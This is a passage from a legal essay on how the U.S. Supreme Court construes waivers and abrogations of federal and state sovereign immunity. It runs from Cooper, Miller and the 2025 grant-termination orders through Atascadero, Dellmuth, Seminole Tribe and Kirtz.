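In a suit between private parties, a judge who finds two plausible readings of a statute has to choose the better one. Cooper would have had a good chance of winning under that approach, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act also protects personal information and courts had allowed damages for distress under it. But he was suing the government, so he had to show that his reading was the only plausible one.

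The standard also makes evidence from outside the text more useful to the government than to the plaintiff. Alito cited the commission's report, written three years after the Act, as confirmation that his reading was reasonable. Cooper could not have won with a similar document, because a report cannot supply a waiver that the text leaves unclear. This is consistent with *Nordic Village*, which requires the government only to offer a plausible reading, and a report can help show that a reading is plausible.

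### Miller and the elements of a claim

Strict construction mattered less in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (2025). All Resort Group, a transportation business in Utah, was insolvent in 2014 when two of its shareholders used about $145,000 of its money to pay their own federal income taxes. The company filed for bankruptcy three years later, and its trustee sued the United States to get the money back. The facts resemble those of *Nordic Village*, which led Congress to rewrite section 106 of the Bankruptcy Code to lift the government's immunity for claims under a long list of other sections.

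The trustee could not use the Code's own provision against fraudulent transfers because it reaches back only two years before the bankruptcy. He instead used section 544(b), which is also on the list. It lets a trustee undo a transfer that is "voidable under applicable law by a creditor", and the trustee has to identify an actual creditor who could have undone it outside bankruptcy. The applicable law here was a Utah statute that lets creditors cancel a transfer if the company was insolvent and received less than fair value.

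The government accepted that All Resort Group had been insolvent and had received nothing. But it argued that no creditor could have undone the payment, because sovereign immunity would have blocked a creditor's suit against the United States under Utah law. Without such a creditor, the trustee could not prove his claim. Three lower courts rejected this argument, reasoning that section 106 had waived immunity for both the Utah claim and the federal one.

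The Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that a waiver gives courts the power to hear a claim but ordinarily does not change its elements, the things a plaintiff has to prove. She relied on the distinction the Court drew in *Meyer* between immunity and the cause of action. Section 106 provides that it creates no "substantive claim for relief or cause of action not otherwise existing". Section 544(a), which concerns other transfers, applies "whether or not such a creditor exists". Congress therefore knew how to remove the need for an actual creditor, but did not do so in section 544(b).

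The trustee objected that this made the waiver pointless, since it let him bring a claim against the federal government that he could never win. Jackson said this argument gained "slightly more traction" but rejected it too, because the waiver still let trustees cancel certain federal tax liens under section 544(a). It also let them use section 544(b) against the few states that had accepted liability under their own fraudulent-transfer laws. Because the trustee had not raised the point in the lower courts, she did not decide whether he could satisfy section 544(b) by showing that a creditor could have sued the two shareholders, who have no immunity.

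Jackson turned to strict construction only after this analysis, as a further reason. Even if the text had permitted the trustee's reading, she wrote, the Court's precedents would have ruled it out, because section 106 did not unmistakably waive immunity for the state-law claim underlying the federal one. She treated legislative history much as Alito had, reasoning that it could not supply a waiver but that the committee reports on the original 1978 law supported the government. Those reports described a policy of reaching roughly the same results in bankruptcy as outside it.

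Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented alone. He thought the majority had itself confused immunity with the cause of action. In his view, the trustee had a good claim because every condition in the Utah statute was met. Immunity was a defense to that claim, and Congress had removed that defense in bankruptcy. Jackson answered that the government was using immunity to show that the trustee could not prove an element of his claim, not to keep him out of court.

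The words "by a creditor" support Jackson's reading, because no actual creditor could have made the United States return this money. But the question was closer than the vote suggests, since most of the appeals courts that had considered it had reached the same conclusion as Gorsuch.

### Terminated grants and the choice of court

The scope of a waiver can also determine which court hears a case. The waiver in section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act excludes money damages, and it does not apply if another statute that consents to suit "expressly or impliedly forbids the relief which is sought". Early in 2025 the new administration began cancelling many federal grants. Many recipients sued under section 702 in federal district courts, and the government argued that these were Tucker Act contract claims that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

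The Supreme Court first took up the argument on April 4, 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*. The Department had terminated grants for training teachers, and eight states had won an order from a judge in Massachusetts requiring it to restore the grants and keep paying while the case went on. The Court suspended the order by five votes to four. It thought the government was likely to show that the judge had no power to issue the order, because section 702 does not extend to orders "to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money".

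The states had a strong precedent in *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), where the Court let a state use section 702 to challenge the government's refusal to reimburse some of its Medicaid costs, even though winning would bring the state money. The 2025 majority acknowledged that a court may set aside an agency's decision even if payment follows, but saw the Massachusetts judge's order as enforcing the grants themselves. Kagan, in dissent, called the majority's reasoning underdeveloped and very possibly wrong.

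Both kinds of order soon appeared in a single case, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. Another judge in Massachusetts had set aside the agency's new guidance on what research it would fund, along with the resulting termination of grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On August 21, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended his ruling on the terminations but left his ruling on the guidance in place. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with both parts. She thought a challenge to the guidance belonged in the trial court and a challenge to the loss of a grant probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, even if both rested on the same legal error. Four justices would have suspended the whole ruling, and the other four would have left it all in force. Chief Justice John Roberts, one of the latter four, reasoned that a court that could set aside the guidance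 could also set aside the resulting terminations.

The choice of court matters because the Court of Federal Claims mostly awards money after the fact and can seldom order an agency to restore a grant. A laboratory may close before the money arrives. Justice Jackson, dissenting in the second case, objected that the split would send grant recipients from court to court to seek a full remedy.

Both orders were provisional and came after hurried briefing. In each, the majority applied limits that Congress had written into section 702 and did not rely on strict construction. Under one of those limits, another statute can take the waiver away by implication, which is unusual because a waiver of immunity itself has to be express.

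### When ordinary tools settle the scope

The government lost *Richlin*, the case that both sides quoted in *Cooper*. Richlin, a security company, had won a contract dispute with the immigration service. The Equal Access to Justice Act lets some parties who defeat the government recover their legal fees, and Richlin asked for its lawyers' paralegal time at the market rate. The government offered only what the law firm had paid for that time, about $35 an hour, and argued that strict construction required the lower rate.

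The Court ruled for Richlin without dissent. It had already held, in a case about a different fee statute, that an "attorney's fee" includes the work of paralegals at market rates, and Alito saw no reason to read this statute differently. After considering the text and that precedent, he found no ambiguity left for strict construction to resolve. *Richlin* and *Cooper*, both written by Alito, are consistent in principle, but Richlin could point to a Supreme Court decision on nearly the same words, while Cooper had only lower-court decisions on similar statutes and a phrase with several established meanings.

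### Filing deadlines

Courts once applied deadlines for suing the government as strictly as other conditions on a waiver, as in the injured seaman's case, *McMahon*. The Supreme Court changed course in *Irwin v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (1990). The department had fired Shirley Irwin, and he had thirty days to file a discrimination suit after receiving notice of his right to sue. The notice reached his lawyer's office while the lawyer was abroad, and Irwin filed 44 days later.

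In such cases against private defendants, courts can extend a deadline if something beyond the plaintiff's control prevented a timely suit, a doctrine called equitable tolling. Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that courts should presume the doctrine also applies to the government. He reasoned that once Congress has waived immunity, applying the doctrine broadens the waiver little, if at all, and is probably what Congress would want. The new presumption did not help Irwin, because his lawyer's absence from the office was ordinary neglect.

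In *United States v. Wong* (2015), the Court considered whether the presumption held against much stronger wording. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a claim that misses either of two deadlines "shall be forever barred". Kwai Fun Wong, who said that immigration officers had wrongly detained her, asked a court for permission to add a claim under the Act before her time ran out, but the court granted it about three weeks after the deadline. The government argued that the deadline was jurisdictional, which would mean that no court could extend it for any reason. The Court had held in 2008 that a similarly worded deadline in the Tucker Act was jurisdictional, which gave the government a good precedent.

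Kagan, writing for five justices, held that courts could extend the deadline. She attributed the Tucker Act decision to old precedent about that statute. For other statutes, she required a clear statement from Congress before treating a deadline as jurisdictional. The phrase "forever barred" was not enough, since many ordinary deadlines use similar words. The government had argued that a deadline attached to a waiver of immunity deserves stricter treatment, but she answered that *Irwin* had rejected that idea. Lane had also lost under a clear-statement rule, but here the government had to find the clear statement. Alito dissented for the other four justices.

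The Court took the same approach in *Wilkins v. United States* (2023), holding six to three that a twelve-year deadline for suing over the government's title to land was not jurisdictional. So courts may be flexible about deadlines for suing the government while remaining strict about what a plaintiff can recover. *Irwin* offers a reason for the difference, which is that extra time for a late claim exposes the government to little liability it had not already accepted. Damages for emotional distress in every willful breach of the Privacy Act could cost far more.

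### Exceptions to the tort waiver

The Federal Tort Claims Act waives immunity broadly, with thirteen exceptions. Strict construction would require reading those exceptions broadly, because a broader exception preserves more immunity. The Court declined to read them that way in *Dolan v. Postal Service* (2006). Barbara Dolan said she tripped over mail a carrier had left on her porch. The government relied on the exception for claims "arising out of the loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail.

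Justice Anthony Kennedy held that the exception did not cover her injury, because it applied to harm people suffer when mail fails to arrive or arrives late, damaged or at the wrong address. He called the general rule of strict construction "unhelpful" here, since reading the exceptions too generously could defeat the central purpose of the Act. He said a court should instead identify all the circumstances that fall within the words and reason of the exception, and include no others.

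The same exception was at issue again in the Supreme Court's *United States Postal Service et al. v. Konan* (2026). Lebene Konan rented out rooms in two houses she owned in Euless, Texas. She alleged that postal workers deliberately withheld her mail and her tenants' mail because they disliked a Black owner renting rooms to white people, and that she lost tenants as a result. The trial court dismissed her tort claims under the postal exception. The appeals court revived them, reasoning that nobody loses something on purpose and that mail cannot miscarry if no one tries to carry it.

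Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter in *Dolan*, wrote for a majority of five that the exception covers deliberate failures to deliver mail. He relied on what the words meant in 1946, when Congress passed the Act. Dictionaries of the time defined a miscarriage of mail as its failure to reach its destination, whatever the cause. Newspapers had used "miscarriage" for stolen letters, and newspapers and courts had called thefts by postal employees a "loss" of mail. He added that the Postal Service receives about 335,000 complaints a year, so lawsuits over undelivered mail could burden the government and the courts.

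Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan, Gorsuch and Jackson. She argued that people say they lost their keys when they misplaced them, not when they gave them away. In her view, "negligent" before "transmission" showed that Congress meant to leave the government liable for at least some deliberate wrongs. The majority's definitions of the other two terms brought nearly all of those wrongs back within the exception. She also quoted *Dolan*'s warning against unduly generous readings.

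Thomas never invoked strict construction, although it would have favored the government and the justices were closely divided. He cited *Dolan* several times and did not question its view of the rule. His opinion therefore leaves that view intact, but it also shows that the view gives a plaintiff little protection when a majority finds that the ordinary meaning of an exception is broad. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the exception bars all of Konan's claims.

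## Suing the states: Atascadero, abrogation and state consent

The words that might lift a state's immunity from suit often come from a different sovereign, the federal government. Congress can abrogate the immunity or offer the state money on condition that it accept suits. A state can also consent through its own laws. The Supreme Court now requires unmistakable words in all three situations, but in 1964 it was willing to infer a state's consent from the business the state had chosen to run.

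### Parden and Edelman

Alabama had owned the Terminal Railway since 1927 and operated it for profit, with about 50 miles of track around the state docks at Mobile. Several injured workers sued under the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, which makes "every common carrier by railroad" in interstate commerce liable to employees hurt on the job. Alabama's constitution provides that the state "shall never be made a defendant" in any court, and the lower courts dismissed the suit.

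In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parden v. Terminal Railway of the Alabama State Docks Department* (1964), Justice William Brennan wrote for five justices that the workers could sue. He thought Congress meant "every" literally. The Court had already applied two other railroad statutes with similarly broad wording to a California-owned line, and exempting state railroads would leave their workers with a right they could not enforce. In his view, the states had surrendered part of their sovereignty when they gave Congress power over interstate commerce. Congress could therefore make submission to suit a condition of running an interstate railroad, and Alabama had accepted that condition by entering the business about twenty years after the Act. The state's constitution made no difference, because a state that could deny its consent under its own law could escape any condition Congress set.

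Justice Byron White, dissenting with three others, agreed that Congress could impose such a condition but saw no sign that it had done so or even considered the matter. The Act expressly removed four defenses that railroads had used against their workers, but not immunity. Courts ordinarily find a waiver of a constitutional right only if there was an "intentional relinquishment or abandonment" of a known right. White did not see how Alabama could have made that choice without being told it had one. He wanted Congress to state such a condition with "unmistakable clarity".

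The Court moved toward White's position within ten years. John Jordan had applied to Illinois for disability benefits under a program that the state and federal governments funded equally. Federal rules gave the state 45 days to decide, but it did not act for almost four months. Jordan sued the responsible officials on behalf of everyone in his position. A judge ordered them to meet the deadlines in future and to pay the benefits they had wrongly withheld from people who applied between July 1968 and April 1971.

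In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, struck out the back payments. *Ex parte Young* allowed the order about future conduct, but the back payments would come out of the state treasury, so that part of Jordan's suit was against Illinois itself and required the state's consent. The appeals court had held that Illinois "constructively consented" by joining the federal program. Rehnquist replied that constructive consent "is not a doctrine commonly associated with the surrender of constitutional rights". Borrowing a test from 1909, he said the Court would find a waiver only where the text stated it in the "most express language" or implied it so overwhelmingly that no other reading was reasonable.

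Rehnquist distinguished *Parden* rather than overruling it. He reasoned that the railroad statute at least authorized suits against a class of defendants that literally included states, while the benefits statute authorized no suits. He also let the Illinois officials raise immunity for the first time on appeal, because he regarded it as close to a limit on the court's own power.

### Atascadero's three holdings

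Douglas Scanlon applied in 1978 to be a graduate student assistant in recreational therapy at Atascadero State Hospital in California. He had diabetes and was blind in one eye, and he claimed that the hospital rejected him solely for those reasons. He sued the hospital and the state's mental health department under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the ban on disability discrimination that Lane later invoked against a federal academy. The Act's remedies provision, section 505(a)(2), fitted Scanlon's case better than Lane's because it covers violations by "any recipient of Federal assistance", and nobody disputed that California was one.

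Scanlon lost five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985). Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion rejected every argument that California had lost its immunity.

Scanlon argued that California had consented to suit in its own constitution, which allows people to sue the state in the manner and courts set by law. Powell read this as permission for the legislature to waive immunity, not as a waiver itself. Even a general waiver would not have been enough, because a state may be willing to face suits in its own courts but not in federal ones. Its law has to specify that it accepts suit in federal court.

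Scanlon also argued that Congress had abrogated the immunity. California had conceded that the Rehabilitation Act rested on section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which lets Congress enforce that amendment's guarantees against the states, and the Court had held in *Fitzpatrick v. Bitzer* (1976) that Congress can abrogate immunity under that power. The remaining question was whether the Act's wording did so. Powell held that Congress has to make its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute". In ordinary English, "any recipient" of federal aid included California, but Powell called the phrase a general authorization to sue and said that the states, given their constitutional role, are not like other recipients. He reasoned that abrogation upsets the usual balance between the federal government and the states, so a court should be certain that Congress wanted it. He added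 that federal judges should be especially careful when the question is whether Congress has enlarged their own power.

The appeals court had relied on a third theory, that California consented by taking the money. Powell answered that accepting federal funds does not amount to consent. Congress would have had to make clear that a state joining the program gave up its immunity, and the Act did not do that. On this theory the state gives the consent, but the text of Congress's offer has to be clear.

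### Brennan's dissent and Powell's reply

Brennan, now in dissent, argued that nobody could seriously doubt what Congress had meant. The federal government gave states more than $31 billion the year Congress considered section 504. The bill's sponsors had complained specifically about state schools and institutions. Agencies had long defined "recipient" in similar civil rights laws to include states, and in 1978 a Senate committee approved regulations that did the same for section 504. Senator Alan Cranston had explained how a winning plaintiff would collect attorney's fees from a state.

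Brennan also thought the rule unfair to Congress. Both houses first passed the bill containing section 504 in October 1972, six months before the decision in which the Court began to demand a clearer statement. After two vetoes, it became law in September 1973. Its drafters could not have known about a test the Court announced twelve years later. Brennan concluded that such rules do not help judges find out what Congress intended, and called them "hurdles to keep the disfavored suits out of the federal courts". The rule probably meant that Scanlon would get nothing, because an order to stop discriminating in the hiring of student assistants was of little use to someone who had presumably finished his degree.

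Brennan also objected to the Court's treatment of California's constitution. A federal court normally reads state law as the state's own courts would, and California's highest court had abandoned the state's immunity from tort suits in 1961 as an "anachronism". He saw no federal interest in setting a stricter test for a state's consent to suit than the state itself would set.

Most of Brennan's dissent was about history. He argued that the Constitution had never contained a general principle of state immunity. The ratification debates were about the clause of Article III covering disputes between a state and citizens of another state. People feared that out-of-state creditors would use it to collect old state debts, defeating the immunity that state law provided. Suits under federal law did not raise this problem, because a state-law defense would not have applied to them. Some delegates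 had welcomed suits against states even over the debts. On this view, the Eleventh Amendment barred the kind of suit people had feared but did not affect claims under federal law, and *Hans v. Louisiana* was wrong.

Powell replied in footnotes that historians and justices had known about the evidence for almost two centuries, and that some of it was ambiguous. He argued that the states would never have ratified a constitution that stripped them of their sovereignty by implication, and that accepting Brennan's view would mean overruling *Hans* and at least sixteen decisions that had followed it. He also denied that the states escaped federal law, because the only issue was whether people could sue them in federal court, and state judges were also bound to enforce federal law.

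The appeal to precedent was the best part of this answer, but it supported the immunity more than the new drafting rule. Powell did not explain why ordinary methods of interpretation would not reveal what Congress wanted. His assurance about state courts held only until *Alden v. Maine* (1999), when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use its ordinary legislative powers to expose states to private suits in their own courts either.

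Congress reversed the result of *Atascadero* on October 21, 1986, less than sixteen months after the decision. Section 1003 of that year's amendments to the Rehabilitation Act, codified as *Civil rights remedies equalization* (1986), lets people sue states in federal court under section 504, three other named civil rights laws, and any other federal law against discrimination by those who receive federal funds. In such cases, it provides, a state "shall not be immune under the Eleventh Amendment". This is about as clear as a statute can be, because it identifies the defendant, the immunity, the court and the violations. Lane later tried to use the section's clause on remedies against the federal government. The section covers only violations after its enactment, so it did not help Scanlon.

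### Welch and Dellmuth

*Parden* was still a precedent, although its reasoning was hard to reconcile with *Atascadero*. Jean Welch, who worked for the Texas highway department, was injured on the dock of a free ferry the department ran at Galveston. She sued under the Jones Act, which lets "any seaman" injured at work claim damages and borrows its remedies from the railroad statute in *Parden*. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Welch v. Texas Department of Highways and Public Transportation* (1987). Powell, writing for four justices, saw no difference between "any seaman" and "any recipient". He overruled *Parden* to the extent it allowed such general language to lift a state's immunity.

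Justice Antonin Scalia supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. Congress had passed both the railroad statute and the Jones Act after *Hans*, when it would have assumed that individuals could not sue states in federal court, so he did not read the statutes' general words to include states. His argument depended on what Congress probably had in mind and did not require a special rule that Congress speak clearly. In *Hilton v. South Carolina Public Railways Commission* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed *Parden*'s interpretation of the railroad statute, but only for suits in state court.

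In 1989 the Court considered the Education of the Handicapped Act, which mentioned the states repeatedly. The Act gave money to states that promised disabled children a suitable education, and it let parents challenge a child's education plan at a hearing and then in court. Russell Muth disputed the plan that a Pennsylvania school district had drawn up for his son Alex, who had a language learning disability, and moved Alex to a private school. The state's review took more than a year. A federal judge found the revised plan adequate but the state's procedures faulty, and ordered the district and the state to reimburse Muth for a year's tuition.

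The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award against Pennsylvania in *Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989), again by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that evidence of an intention to abrogate "must be both unequivocal and textual". He considered legislative history useless, because a court does not need it when the text is unmistakable and cannot use it to satisfy the test otherwise. Kennedy admitted that the Act's many references to states made them "logical defendants" and supported an inference that Congress expected people to sue them for damages. But he held that a "permissible inference" was not enough, because the test required Congress to declare its intention.

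Muth had cited section 1003, which Congress passed after he sued, as evidence of what Congress had wanted all along. Kennedy used it against him, reasoning that its explicit wording made the older Act look ambiguous. Brennan found this astonishing. Congress had made section 1003 so explicit because *Atascadero* had held that an earlier statute was not clear enough, so the contrast showed only that Congress had once thought less explicit wording would suffice. In 1975, when Congress passed the provision Muth relied on, it would have needed "a particularly effective crystal ball" to foresee the new test, Brennan wrote, because the Court's decisions still allowed judges to consult legislative history and draw inferences from a statute's structure.

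He also cited Scalia's reasoning in *Welch*. If judges should read old statutes in light of what Congress then reasonably assumed about the law, they should also do so when the assumption favors the plaintiff. Kennedy replied that a Congress familiar with the law of immunity would hardly have decided to "drop coy hints" and stop there. That is a fair point, but it does not answer the objection, because a Congress following the law of 1975 would not have considered its text a hint. Kennedy's real reason was that "imperfect confidence will not suffice" when the balance between state and federal power is at stake.

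Scalia, whose vote was necessary to the result, joined the majority on the understanding that Congress did not have to mention immunity or the Eleventh Amendment if its text clearly subjected states to suits for damages. Congress mentioned both expressly anyway. In 1990 it added a section to the education statute, now codified as *Abrogation of State sovereign immunity*, that opens with almost the same words as section 1003. This was the second time in about four years that Congress had corrected the Court, and in neither case did the plaintiff who had exposed the problem get the money.

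### Clear words without a valid power

Congress must also have the constitutional power to abrogate a state's immunity, and some of its clearest statutes have failed to do so because it lacked that power.

The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 lets a Native American tribe offer slot machines and casino games only under an agreement with the surrounding state. It requires the state to negotiate in good faith and lets the tribe sue in federal court if the state does not. The Seminole Tribe sued Florida and its governor in 1991. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996), Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, found that the text clearly expressed Congress's intent to abrogate the states' immunity. The Act puts the burden of proof "upon the State" and provides that the court "shall order the State" to reach an agreement. These provisions do not mention immunity,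 but they plainly treat the state as the defendant in a lawsuit, whereas the statute in *Dellmuth* had mostly referred to states as responsible for running schools.

The tribe lost because the Court held that Congress lacked the power to abrogate the state's immunity. Congress had passed the Act under its authority over commerce with the tribes, which comes from Article I of the Constitution, the source of most of its legislative powers. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), the Court had allowed abrogation under the Article I power over interstate commerce, though no majority agreed on why. Rehnquist accepted that the two powers could not be distinguished, and the Court overruled *Union Gas*. He reasoned that the Eleventh Amendment limits what federal courts may hear under Article III, and that Congress cannot use Article I to override that limit. Congress can still abrogate immunity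 under the Fourteenth Amendment, because that amendment came later and restricts the states directly. Four justices dissented.

The clarity of the gaming statute hurt the tribe. Justice David Souter suggested reading it to allow suits only against state officials, which would have avoided the constitutional problem. Rehnquist refused because the text clearly meant the state. He also refused to let the tribe sue the governor under *Ex parte Young*, because Congress had created a detailed procedure with mild sanctions, ending with federal rules for the tribe's gaming if negotiation and mediation failed. An order against the governor could carry much harsher penalties.

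Congress has since had to rely mainly on section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which lets it only remedy or prevent violations of that amendment. College Savings Bank, a New Jersey company that sold certificates of deposit for future college costs, accused a Florida agency with a competing tuition plan of false advertising. A 1992 statute provided that states "shall not be immune" from such claims, under the Eleventh Amendment or any other doctrine. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid Postsecondary Education Expense Board* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the statute had not validly abrogated Florida's immunity. Scalia explained that the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process, but a business has no property right in being free from a competitor's false claims about the competitor's own product. The statute therefore did not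 remedy or prevent a violation of the amendment.

In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), Frederick Allen sued North Carolina for putting some of his videos and photographs online without permission. He had spent years recording the recovery of a wreck off the state's coast, believed to be Blackbeard's flagship. A 1990 statute clearly removed the states' immunity from copyright suits, but all nine justices agreed that the suit was barred. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court explained that clear wording was not enough, because Congress also needed the constitutional power to remove the immunity. *Seminole Tribe* and a companion decision to *College Savings Bank* ruled out relying on the Article I power over copyrights and patents. Section 5 did not help because Congress had found only about a dozen possible examples of infringement by states, too few to suggest a pattern of unconstitutional conduct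 that could justify exposing every state to every copyright claim.

### What a state can agree to

If Congress cannot abrogate a state's immunity, it might still ask the state to waive it. College Savings Bank and the federal government argued that Florida had waived its immunity. The 1992 statute had made unambiguously clear that a state engaging in the regulated activity would face suits, and Florida had voluntarily entered a business that private companies also ran. Even the four dissenters in *Parden* had accepted that Congress could impose waiver as a condition of engaging in an activity if it did so clearly.

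Scalia rejected the argument and overruled what was left of *Parden*. He pointed out that almost any federal law can be described as an offer that people accept by doing what the law regulates. If that counted as consent, Congress could do by "waiver" what *Seminole Tribe* had forbidden it to do by abrogation. He called the two "the same side of the same coin". The bank proposed limiting the theory to commercial activities that a state could realistically give up, but Scalia thought this had no more basis in tradition than limiting it to "the last Friday of the month". A state has to declare its consent clearly or go to federal court voluntarily, and going to court voluntarily raises the question of which of the state's lawyers can make that choice.

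The Court left conditions on federal money intact. Scalia reasoned that Congress owes the states no funds, so a state that refuses the terms loses only a gift, whereas Florida would have had to leave a business it was otherwise free to run. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that a sufficiently large gift leaves a state no more choice than a penalty does. Scalia answered "Perhaps so", and noted that the Court had already said a financial inducement could become coercive. The distinction is hard to draw in close cases, but it explains why section 1003 has remained useful. Congress worded the section as an abrogation, but it applies to recipients of federal money, and appeals courts have generally treated a state that takes such money after 1986 as having agreed to its terms.

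A condition of this kind still has to be clear about the relief it covers. Harvey Sossamon, a Texas prisoner, complained that his prison kept inmates from religious services while they were confined to their cells for breaking rules, and let no one worship in its chapel. The Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 forbids substantial burdens on prisoners' religious exercise in programs that receive federal money. It lets a person sue and obtain "appropriate relief against a government", and expressly defines a government to include a state. Sossamon sought damages and an order changing the policies.

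In *Sossamon v. Texas* (2011), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that Texas had not consented to pay damages. He reasoned that what counts as "appropriate" relief depends on context, and that damages may well be inappropriate against a sovereign. Sossamon, the plaintiff, noted that the Act limits the federal government to "injunctive or declaratory relief" when it sues, which suggested that the broader phrase for private plaintiffs covered more. Texas replied that states have no immunity from suits by the United States, so Congress needed to rule out damages there but not in private suits. Thomas found both explanations plausible, which under *Nordic Village* and *Lane* was enough for the state to win.

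Sossamon also compared federal funding to a contract. Someone who breaks a contract normally owes damages even if the contract doesn't mention them, he argued, so a state that accepted the money should have expected to pay. Thomas replied that the Court had used this comparison only to limit liability, never to expand it, and that a contract with a sovereign traditionally gives no right to damages unless the sovereign consents. Section 1003 did not establish that consent either. It extends to other statutes "prohibiting discrimination", and a state could reasonably think that a statute banning substantial burdens was not one of them.

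Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Breyer dissented, and Kagan took no part. Thomas's reading follows from the earlier cases but fits the text poorly. "Appropriate relief" mentions neither court orders nor damages, yet the phrase must cover some form of relief. The Court later took up the separate question of damages against individual prison officials under the same Act in *Landor v. Louisiana* (2026).

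### Consent found in the Constitution's structure

Since 2006 the Court has recognized another form of state consent that does not require clear words. It holds that the states agreed to certain suits when they ratified the Constitution, and it infers that agreement from history and from the nature of the powers they gave the federal government.

In *Central Virginia Community College v. Katz* (2006), a bankrupt bookseller's representative sought to recover payments the bookseller had made to state colleges while insolvent. Section 106 of the Bankruptcy Code declares that the states' immunity "is abrogated", but *Seminole Tribe* appeared to make this ineffective because the bankruptcy power is in Article I. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, held that the abrogation did not matter because the states had agreed at the founding not to assert immunity in bankruptcy proceedings.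 He inferred this agreement from the founders' desire for a uniform bankruptcy law, since one state might imprison a debtor whom another had released, and from an early Congress's decision to let federal courts free such debtors from state prisons.

The Court went further in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021). The Natural Gas Act lets a company with federal approval for a pipeline sue to condemn the land it needs, but does not mention state-owned land. New Jersey, which owned interests in some of the land on PennEast's route, argued that Congress had to speak unmistakably before a private company could take a state to court. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, again for a majority of five. He reasoned that the federal government had always been able to take land for public purposes and to let private companies do so, that the states had accepted this power in 1788, and that Congress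 did not need especially clear words to delegate it.

In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), five justices applied the same idea to the power to raise armies. Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and Army reservist, came back from Iraq with damaged lungs and said Texas would not give him a job he could do. A federal statute lets returning service members sue state employers in state court. The statute refers to states expressly, but the states' consent had to come from the Constitution, whose clauses on the armed forces contain nothing about suits against states. Breyer found that consent in the states' complete surrender of the power to wage war.

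The usual way to reconcile these decisions with *Atascadero* is to say that they do not involve an ordinary waiver. If the states gave up their immunity on a subject when they joined the Union, they have had none on that subject since, so a later statute has no immunity to remove. This is logical, but the Court infers the states' consent from purpose, debate and early practice, a method it forbids elsewhere. In *Dellmuth*, Kennedy had dismissed similar evidence as irrelevant to what Congress intended.

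It is also hard to say which powers qualify. Roberts and Breyer asked whether a federal power was "complete in itself". Brennan had quoted the same phrase in *Parden* from an 1824 opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who applied it to the commerce power and to "all others vested in congress". If completeness were the test, *Seminole Tribe* should have been decided the other way.

A better defense of the structural cases starts from *Hans*, which inferred the states' immunity from history. If history can establish the immunity, it would be strange to demand express text for its limits. But this defense also lends support to Brennan's complaint that the Court demanded much more of Congress in *Atascadero* than it had of the Constitution in *Hans*.

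## What counts as clear when no set words are required

Justice Scalia joined the majority in *Dellmuth* on the understanding that Congress could expose a state to damages without mentioning immunity. The Court has since said the same of every kind of sovereign. In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Centro de Periodismo* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Court had found a statute clear enough in only two situations. In the first, the statute states outright that a sovereign loses its immunity, as the copyright statute in *Allen* did. In the second, it creates a cause of action and authorizes people to bring that claim against a government. The second kind of statute need not mention immunity, because a court that upheld the immunity would have to dismiss the suits Congress had allowed.

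This cause-of-action route is consistent with *Meyer*, which treated immunity and the cause of action as separate questions, because one provision can settle both if it makes the government a defendant. The surveillance statute in *Al-Haramain* did not make the government a defendant.

The U.S. Supreme Court had already taken this approach in two employment cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed the first, *Kimel v. Florida Board of Regents* (2000), in *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024). *Kimel* concerned the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which uses the enforcement section of an older statute on wages and hours. That section allows suits "against any employer (including a public agency)", and another section of the older statute defines a public agency to include the government of a state. The Court held that these provisions together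 plainly exposed the states to damages, but that Congress lacked the constitutional power to do this. In *Nevada Department of Human Resources v. Hibbs* (2003), it found the Family and Medical Leave Act just as clear, because that Act also lets employees sue their employers and treats governments as employers.

### From "any person" to a federal agency

Reginald Kirtz borrowed money from the Rural Housing Service, a lender within the Department of Agriculture, and said he had repaid it in full by mid-2018. The Department kept telling TransUnion, a company that compiles credit reports, that his account was past due. Kirtz disputed the entry, and TransUnion notified the Department, but he said the Department did nothing. He sued for damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Three federal appeals courts had allowed such suits against federal agencies, and two had held that immunity barred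 them.

Gorsuch, writing for all nine justices in *Kirtz*, held that Congress had waived the immunity. The sections he relied on do not mention it, but they connect as follows:

1. A "person" who supplies information to a credit-reporting company must investigate an entry that a consumer disputes and correct any mistake.
2. A consumer can recover damages from "any person" who willfully or negligently fails to do so.
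3. The Act defines a person to include a "government or governmental subdivision or agency".
4. That definition applies throughout the Act.

Two other sections support this reading. Each exempts federal agencies from a rule about what a "person" may do or receive, and neither exemption would be needed if agencies were not persons.

Congress wrote the definition in 1970, when consumers could sue only credit-reporting companies and the users of their reports. It extended liability to "any person" in 1996. The waiver depends on reading the two texts together, and Gorsuch did not look for evidence that anyone in Congress had noticed their combined effect. This follows from the method in *Lane*. Speeches and committee reports cannot supply a waiver that the text lacks, so a waiver that is in the text does not need their support.

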